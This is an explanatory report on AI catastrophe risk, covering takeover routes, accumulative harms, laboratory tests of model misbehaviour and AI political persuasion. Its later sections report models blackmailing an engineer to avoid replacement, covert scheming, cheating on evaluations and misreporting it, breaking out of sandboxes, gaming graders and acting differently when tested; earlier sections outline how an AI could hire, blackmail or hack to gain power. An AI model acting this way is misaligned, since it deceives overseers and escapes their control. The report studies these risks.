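### How software could act on the physical world

An AI system could get people to work for it instead of using robots. It could pay them with money it got by stealing, investing or selling services, or it could persuade or blackmail them. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, from September 2026, the AI professor Toby Walsh describes how Stanford researchers used AI to design 16 new viruses. They sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which sent back the viruses in test tubes. An AI system could place a similar order. But any of the people it hired might become suspicious, so a large operation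 would be hard to hide.

An AI system could also hack existing machines. Keeping equipment off the internet helps, but in 2010 the Stuxnet worm disabled Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. Power grids, vehicles and automated laboratories would be more useful to the system than most factory robots. *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes, which in practice often means an arm fixed in one place. A system that seized a car plant's welding arms could wreck the plant, but could not send them to repair a power station.

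Autonomous weapons would let an AI system threaten or kill people directly. Carlsmith adds that deterrence might fail against a system with no known location to strike back at. However, a system that attacked the people who run power stations and chip factories would endanger its own supply of electricity and chips, unless machines could do their jobs.

### A robot industry that builds itself

The fourth route would supply those machines. If 1,000 robots can double their own number every year, along with all the factories, mines and power stations they need, there will be 2,000 robots after one year, 4,000 after two and about a million after ten. The growth rate depends on how long the whole industry, including suppliers, takes to copy itself.

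*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, using US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If AI and robots did all the work, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be no one to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce rather than investing it. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

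Binder assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human cognitive work. He expects a slow start because robots and machine tools would be scarce, with total production taking several years to double. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss much faster growth, with doubling times as short as a week. At that pace, output would rise a millionfold in 20 weeks, so natural resources would soon limit growth. Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: people working under AI direction, machines that reproduce without human help, and finally manufacturing with atomic precision.

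Current growth is much slower. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, and it expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. The number of humanoid robots is growing faster, but from almost nothing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* gives the IFR's lower count of 7,000, which excludes consumer and military models. Many of these robots went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data, and did no productive work.

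| | Level in 2025 | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 million | About 8 years, at 9% a year | IFR |
| Robotic arms made per year | 570,000 | About 8 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Four-legged robots made per year | 81,000 | 10 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Humanoid robots made per year | 16,000 | 6 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Output of a fully automated economy | Does not exist | About 1 year | Binder |

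These figures show how far away a self-building industry is, but not how fast it would grow once robots became good enough to replace workers. Denain and Rivière estimate how production would respond if demand surged at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, because current output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even the higher figure would leave machines dependent on human labour for years. The estimate assumes people run the expansion and leaves out robots building robots, which could speed up the later stages.

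### Is intelligence the same as power?

Walsh thinks many takeover stories confuse the two. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. Walsh replies in his CNA commentary that the system would need planning permission for its factories. Interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers, as people already do with data centres.

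This is a good objection to any scenario that assumes a clever plan is enough. Carlsmith largely agrees, saying that getting power is much harder than seeking it and that beating the best individual humans is not the same as beating well-equipped human organisations. But in Walsh's example, the AI system acts openly against everyone's wishes. A system could instead gain influence by selling useful goods and services, and its customers and owners would then apply for the permits. Binder similarly argues that if one US state banned the robots used in automated industry, builders could move to the next, and that a country that refused them would fall behind one that did not.

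Friction would still slow things down and give people time to notice a problem, but it is less certain that they would use that time. Carlsmith compares the risk to climate change, which remains unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

Walsh also argues that killing everyone would be remarkably hard. Viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly, and even a nuclear war might kill about half of humanity, mostly through famine. This weakens the case for extinction more than the case for takeover, because machines could control what happens to humans without killing them all, as humans do with chimpanzees.

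Finally, a sceptic can grant that every step is possible but deny that this makes the whole sequence likely. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. He says that his scenario feels very specific, that such visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discusses it with already worry about it. But he argues that a rough number is more useful than a vague phrase such as "significant risk", because it lets others see which premise they reject. That justifies writing the numbers down without giving an independent reason to believe them. The argument makes takeover a risk worth investigating, but estimating that risk requires evidence about the third and fifth premises that reasoning alone can't provide.

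### What a takeover would require

A takeover does not require an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith's argument still applies if progress is gradual, or if many AI systems have similar abilities and no single one dominates. People could lose control if most of the best systems sought power and ran most of the economy. A sudden acceleration would make this more likely, because people would have less time to learn from early failures and a system a few months ahead of its rivals would have a bigger advantage.

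A takeover does not require robots if enough people do the physical work, willingly or not. But the AI system would then depend on people who could refuse, organise or cut the power. A self-sustaining robot industry would end that dependence, so robots matter more for keeping control than for gaining it. The same industry could serve a human ruler. Binder warns that a government with no need for taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even if every machine obeyed orders.

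## How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers think that smaller harms, such as civil discord, market chaos and cognitive decline, could combine into an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A takeover, by contrast, would have one main cause, AI systems that seek power. The smaller harms seem less dangerous than a takeover because societies have survived riots, crashes and lost skills before.

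### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is one overwhelming event, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many smaller disruptions that weaken institutions over years, until a shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a major effect.

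Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and trading programs have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets, and the losses lead to riots. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

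A decisive catastrophe starts with a single AI system that can reach every part of society. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause separate problems, each in only some parts of society, and the damage grows as these problems interact. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control over the most advanced AI to address decisive catastrophes. For accumulative ones, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find.

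However, her scenario doesn't isolate the effect of accumulated harms. She argues that a modest shock should be enough to cause a catastrophe once institutions are fragile, but an attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for any society. A more telling scenario would start with the kind of blackout that countries now recover from in days, and explain why this one brought down a government.

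### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar theory into three claims:

1. AI will cause several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. These harms will interact, and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

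Bales initially assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, and that no AI agent has limitless goals like the paperclip maximiser's. He makes these assumptions to keep takeover out of the starting point, and drops them when he asks where a polycrisis might lead.

The first claim depends partly on how one counts harms, so a long list of them is not in itself a sign of greater danger. Bales points out that disinformation spread on Monday and disinformation spread on Tuesday could count as two harms, but that dividing them this way would be neither natural nor useful. Counting also affects the second claim. Disinformation and the riots it provokes interact strongly if one counts them as two harms but not if one counts them as a single harm, although the damage is the same.

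Bales supports the second claim mainly by arguing that all harms draw on the same capacity to respond, so one harm can make another worse even if they have nothing else in common. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes a country harder to govern. Frequent attacks and accidents use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves with private healthcare and gated communities, which may leave the most powerful people with the least reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

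A hypothetical example shows how much interaction between shocks could matter. Suppose a market crash and a wave of riots each have a 10% chance of happening each year. If they are independent, both happen in 1% of years. If a crash triples the chance of riots to 30%, both happen in 3% of years. The chance of at least one stays at 19%, as long as riots remain 10% likely in years without a crash. If a third shock is also 10% likely on its own, and its chance triples with each of the other two that happens, all three happen in 2.7% of years, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Interaction therefore most increases the chance of the rarest and worst years, for which there is the least data.

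Interaction can also reduce harm. In Bales's example, dramatic AI accidents lead to careful regulation, which prevents other harms. If the first shock halved the chance of the second, both would happen in only 0.5% of years. Bales sets such cases aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it can't show whether harms mostly worsen or reduce one another. He claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate.

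For the third claim, he describes three possible endings. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control. Competition could push everyone to hand decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing. Or AI systems could seize power from a society that had already handed much of it to them and was too disorganised to resist. A less capable system could succeed against such a society, so a polycrisis would make takeover more likely, though takeover could also happen without one.

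### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they need people's labour and consent. Binder's warning about governments that don't need taxpayers or soldiers is one version of this argument, which also applies to companies that don't need workers. In both cases, people may keep the vote but lose the influence that came from being able to withhold their labour.

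Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from automation could pay for lobbying and AI-generated media in favour of looser rules, which would let them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people might live well but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic interests.

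Competition could drive this process even where people still work alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, describes teams of people and AI whose work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone. If such teams are more efficient, they will still win business, and more of the economy will come to work the way they do.

States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by taxes on AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money makes the state less dependent on its citizens' work. The paper adds that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government.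 Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose economic leverage, though Norway still depends on its workers far more than a fully automated state would.

It is also uncertain whether AI would make human labour worthless. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a model in which automation shrinks the set of tasks that need people, while better tools and more capital can make the remaining human work more valuable. If half of those tasks disappeared but the work in each remaining one became three times as valuable, total labour income would rise by half. Labour income collapses only if tasks disappear faster than the value of the remaining work grows. But higher wages might not preserve workers' influence. A government that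 got 95% of its revenue from AI companies could ignore workers even if their pay had doubled.

### Links between the five threats

All these theories depend on one harm causing or worsening another. Bales mentions several such links. For example, inequality could worsen disinformation, because alienated people may be easier to mislead, and lost skills could weaken human intervention. The table applies the same reasoning to the five threats.

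| Link | How it could work | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway intelligence to takeover | Developers have less time to test each system | Testers miss more dangerous faults when companies shorten the tests |
| Runaway intelligence to civil discord | Sudden automation puts many people out of work | Unrest rises more where AI replaces more workers than in otherwise similar places |
| Civil discord to market chaos | False reports move prices | Prices jump just after a fake report, with no real news to explain it |
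| Market chaos to civil discord | Crashes destroy savings, jobs and trust | People who lose money become more hostile to opponents than similar people who don't |
| Civil discord to takeover | Divided governments can't agree on safeguards | Polarised legislatures respond more slowly to the same warnings |
| Cognitive decline to takeover | Supervisors lose the expertise to check AI's work | Experts randomly assigned to rely on AI for months later miss more planted errors |
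| Cognitive decline to civil discord | People stop checking claims themselves | Long-term AI use, assigned at random, makes people believe more falsehoods |
| Cognitive decline to market chaos | Staff can't step in when trading programs fail | Staff who rely on the programs do worse in emergency drills than those who keep practising |
| Market chaos to runaway intelligence | A crash cuts investment and slows AI progress | Companies reduce research computing after they lose funding |

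The last link would reduce the danger, at least for a while. For every link, researchers have to rule out a common cause. If AI use grows quickly, disinformation and deskilling could both increase even though neither affects the other. Reducing one would then not reduce the other.

A link between two harms could also be real but too weak or too brief to matter. A fake report that moves prices for ten minutes would show that discord can affect markets, but it would hardly bring society closer to collapse. The theories require effects that last until the next shock. An accumulative catastrophe also requires several links to hold at once, on a national or global scale.

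### Thresholds and recovery

Nobody has said how much damage would add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers could set thresholds using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but she leaves the values to future work. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of the economy and various political indicators, but they leave open whether there are tipping points. If labour's share fell from 60% to 40%, for example, researchers would not know whether workers could still regain what they had lost.

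It is hardest to establish that the harm would be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, evidence of severe disruption does not show that extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment would follow, because each also requires recovery to fail. Delegating decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment if people can still take them back.

Whether damage accumulates depends on how quickly societies recover. Suppose, again for illustration, that each shock reduces a society's capacity to respond by 10 points, and that the society regains 4 points a year. Shocks three years apart do no lasting damage, but shocks two years apart leave the society 2 points weaker each time. At that two-year interval, the decline stops if experience raises the recovery rate to 5 points a year, and is twice as fast if exhaustion lowers it to 3.

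History gives some support to the hopeful version. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris et al., 2024) examined population changes over 30,000 years of prehistory and found that populations that suffered frequent downturns became better at resisting and recovering from later ones. The evidence comes from 16 locations, according to *Historical data suggest hard knocks to human societies build long-term resilience* (2024), a summary of the study. Farming and herding societies had more crises but were also more resilient overall. However, population size doesn't show who held power, so the study has little bearing on gradual disempowerment.

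Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses did not end humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies were growing again within two years, so Covid is good evidence that shocks can spread worldwide but not that they are hard to recover from.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes problems worse but neglects feedback that corrects them. People who feel threatened organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in 2023. Countries also differ in their institutions, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's worker protections may help it absorb job losses. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment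 therefore seems unlikely to him.

This is a fair criticism of any scenario that assumes a passive public. But the machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and the writers had leverage because studios needed scripts. If AI removed that need, a strike would achieve much less, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier dangers may have been lucky. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

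The theories are hard to disprove because they give no threshold or date, so damage could be building up unseen even in years without a collapse. They do suggest some things to check, though. In some ecosystems, recovery from small disturbances slows before an abrupt change. If the accumulative theory is right, countries that rely heavily on AI should likewise take longer and longer to recover from similar outages, crashes and disinformation campaigns. Steady or faster recovery would count against the theory, as would evidence that the links in the table are weak or mostly dampen harm.

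Gradual disempowerment needs a different test, since it could happen while everything ran smoothly. If the theory is right, governments will listen less to citizens as they depend less on citizens' labour. Pensioners are a possible but weak counterexample. Most no longer work, and politicians in many democracies still court them, but they live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. Stronger evidence against the theory would be a country where labour's share of income fell sharply over many years while ordinary people kept as much influence over policy as before.

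## Laboratory tests of AI models and robots

Researchers can begin to check Carlsmith's premise that safe AI systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. They put models in situations where they would gain by breaking the rules, and count how often they break them. Researchers can learn much less this way about whether misbehaviour would grow until people lost control.

### How a staged test works

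Researchers give a model a task, tools such as email or a computer for running programs, and an invented situation in which breaking a rule would help it finish the task or avoid being shut down. The same model can act differently each time, so they run the scenario many times. People or another AI model then check the records to find how often the model broke the rule, such as in 30 of 100 runs.

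In a well-known early case, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, the model read emails hinting that a newer model would soon replace it. In 84% of runs, it blackmailed the engineer responsible by threatening to leak private information, even when the test specified that the replacement would have similar values.

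Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of self-preservation. But Anthropic wrote the story, so the 84% measures how often the model used an opportunity the story gave it, not how often such opportunities arise. The model may also have been continuing a familiar plot in which a threatened machine fights back. The engineer would be no better off in that case, but a model following a plot might behave differently in a less dramatic setting.

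### What later models did

OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research then showed that training can suppress some of this behaviour. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that teaching the model o3 to reason about written rules against scheming cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, although rare but serious failures remained.

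Models still broke rules in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and some targeted systems unrelated to the task. More capable models did not cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that training matters more than ability. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but when it asked them about their cheating, they admitted it was wrong less than half the time.

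Anthropic's latest figures cover more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to contain a model's actions. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks could not be solved inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

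| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The last two models differ by only about four scenarios. The fall from 39% to 3.1% over two updates within the Mythos line is much more important. The sandbox results support Carlsmith's suggestion that penalties in training might work well, unless the newer model has mainly become better at recognising tests.

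### Training that favours the grader

One step in the takeover argument is that a system may learn to pursue its score, which in much of today's training comes from an automated grader. This step is hard to test because, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers want looks the same as one that aims only for a high score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of o3 from early and late in a single training run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty; the other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that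 it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise over about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise more often in the first case than in the second, the opposite of what a model that followed its developers' wishes would have done. The gap between the two cases grew from 16 points to 78 over the training run. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before the extra training on the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that honesty would score well.

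The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, and in trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, company leaders and the law changed much less. But of the four tests that Højmark and colleagues examined most closely, only two showed a clear rise in that influence, and the other two gave mixed results.

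These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the study does not establish that the models people use behave this way. It does show that training for capability alone can push a model towards pleasing its grader, which supports the takeover argument's claim that models pursue the score. The argument's next step, that a model pursuing high scores would seek power, has less support. Højmark and colleagues suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize control of the scoring, but their experiments did not test for that.

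### Models that suspect a test

A model that aims to please its grader would behave well whenever it recognised a safety test, and models are recognising such tests more often. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken suspicion with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the choices changed. The objection is fair because without this information nobody can tell whether the sandbox figure of 3.1% is too low or too high.

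Some evidence suggests that laboratory tests understate how often AI models misbehave. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In one test designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When the researcher added a line explaining that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary coding task that was not designed to tempt it. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

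OpenAI and Apollo's study also found that covert actions increased when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Part of the drop in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have occurred because the model got better at recognizing tests and behaved accordingly.

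A more recent OpenAI study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found an error in the other direction. It compared how well six models respected warnings in a staged test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models often mentioned being tested, but some guessed wrong about the test's purpose. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they often ignored the warnings and succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The tests only approximately matched the real sessions, but the result shows that models don't always behave better when they suspect a test.

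Researchers can't easily fix this by reading a model's reasoning. In AISI's cheating tests, some models wrote almost nothing about the step that broke the rules. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team anticipated. More realistic tests should help, but Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

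### From a test rate to a rate in use

Even a model that never suspected it was being tested would probably misbehave at a different rate in ordinary use. Most of Anthropic's sandbox tasks could not be done within the rules, unlike most ordinary jobs. Developers also often turn off or weaken safeguards for a test to see what the model itself would do.

A low rate can still matter when millions of copies are running. Suppose people give a model a billion tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 offers a reason and an opportunity to break out of its limits. If the model breaks out in 3.1% of those cases, there will be 3,100 violations a day. If safeguards stop 99% of them, 31 will still get through. Only the 3.1% comes from the sandbox test, and the other numbers are invented. If opportunities were a thousand times rarer, about one violation a month would get through.

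Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million of the company's own transcripts from tests, training and other work. The scan found four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, or about one in 120 million transcripts. An earlier scan covered only the 141,000 or so transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. The rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted, and the second figure is a better guide to what happens when a model has the opportunity.

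Averages can also hide situations in which a model nearly always misbehaves. When Anthropic replayed a July 2026 cybersecurity test from a single point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began attacking a real software project in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a situation that makes one copy misbehave will probably make many others misbehave too.

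Thousands of separate violations would not add up to a takeover, though, because most would be minor, and a takeover would require copies to work together or one copy to succeed somewhere critical. But in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

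### Robots run by language models

Robots add a second problem because a model that controls one can cause physical harm just by being clumsy. Many current robots use one language model to plan and a separate model to turn the plan into movements. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs (2025) tested only the planning in *Butter-Bench*. They connected six language models to a small wheeled robot with no arms and asked the models to deliver butter in an office. For comparison, three people drove the same robot with the same tools.

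| Task | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which one contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for the recipient to confirm the pickup | 20% | 67% |
| Divide a long route into short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score of the models across all the tasks, at 40%, compared with 95% for the humans. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, a difference of one successful run out of 30, because each model tried each task only five times. Another Google model, specially trained for robotics, scored only 27%. The 60% score for route planning also overstates the models' ability, because Sharrock and colleagues attributed it to luck.

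Some failures were dangerous even though the model had no harmful goal. One model noticed stairs and moved closer to photograph them as a warning, but steered so badly that the robot drove off the edge. In a stress test, the researchers let the battery run low, made the model think that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, but it may not have understood that the document was confidential. It is hard to tell from this kind of test whether a model is willing to break rules or has misread what it sees.

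A robot can also do harm by obeying a bad instruction or by treating people unequally. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) proposes tests for both, with tasks that include rescuing people, helping at home and deciding how close to come to a person. It cites an earlier study in which a robotics program identified images of Black people as human less often than images of other people, an error that could affect whom a rescue robot helps.

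Language models had already beaten people in many tests of analytical reasoning when Sharrock and colleagues ran Butter-Bench, so robot control was far behind software skill. The 40% result is now more than a year old and probably too low for current models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations, and Mythos 5.2 can find 89.6% of a set of 1,829 known software flaws. But better planning closes only part of the gap. Sharrock and colleagues thought that chores such as unloading a dishwasher were limited by the model that controls movement, which Butter-Bench does not test. For now, a misbehaving AI system could probably do much more damage through a computer network than with a robot body.

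## Experiments on political persuasion and division

AI systems can also influence people just by talking to them. Warnings about civil discord usually mix three claims: that AI changes people's opinions, that it makes them believe falsehoods, and that it makes them hate the other side. Each could be true without the others. For example, a voter might change her mind about a tax after reading accurate figures, without becoming misinformed or more hostile, and someone with only accurate beliefs can still hate everyone who votes differently.

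### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the first claim, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. The models were instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Their ratings moved 9.4 points towards the AI's side compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

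A nine-point shift is a change in the average score, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If 100 people all move from 30 to 39, the average rises by nine points, but they all still disagree.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. Giving the model information about each person so it could tailor its arguments added only 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

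Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. The second result deserves more weight because Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to detect differences that most experiments would miss.

Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently after the main training run. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a small, freely available model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model choose the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Limiting access to the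 biggest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from a small propaganda group.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares newer AI systems with ordinary online workers, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, though only in typed conversations, where debaters can't use their voice or physical presence.

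Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before three national elections, with 2,306 participants in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. Each chatbot supported one of two candidates, chosen at random. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations in the United States moved people 2 to 3 points towards that candidate on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, while likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump.

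Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The corresponding gaps were 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. Each gap is between groups whose chatbots argued for opposing candidates, so a single chatbot had a smaller effect.

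Lin and colleagues told the American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real purpose only afterwards. Voters would probably be more suspicious of a chatbot that carried a campaign's logo, so the result is a better guide to what a secretly partisan assistant could do than to what an openly partisan one could.

### What a few points would mean in an election

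The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. The largest comparable rise in the Canadian experiment was 7.2 points, for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, and a campaign gets some of them to talk with its chatbot. The table shows how many votes the candidate would gain if people voted as they said they would, and how many of those votes would remain if two-thirds of the effect faded.

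| Share of voters who have the conversation | Effect on them | Votes gained at once | Votes left after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1 points | 4,300 | 1,400 |
| 2% | 7.2 points | 14,400 | 4,800 |
| 30% | 2.1 points | 64,000 | 21,000 |
| 30% | 7.2 points | 216,000 | 72,000 |

The gain in the first row is 0.04% of all votes, and it shrinks to about 0.01% after a month. That would matter only in an extremely close race, although a vote taken from the main rival changes the lead by two votes. The real gain could be even smaller, since people who agree to talk with a candidate's chatbot may already support the candidate, and the rival can use a chatbot too.

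The share of voters reached matters as much as the size of the effect. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one point, but advertisements reach people who never asked for them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a paid survey.

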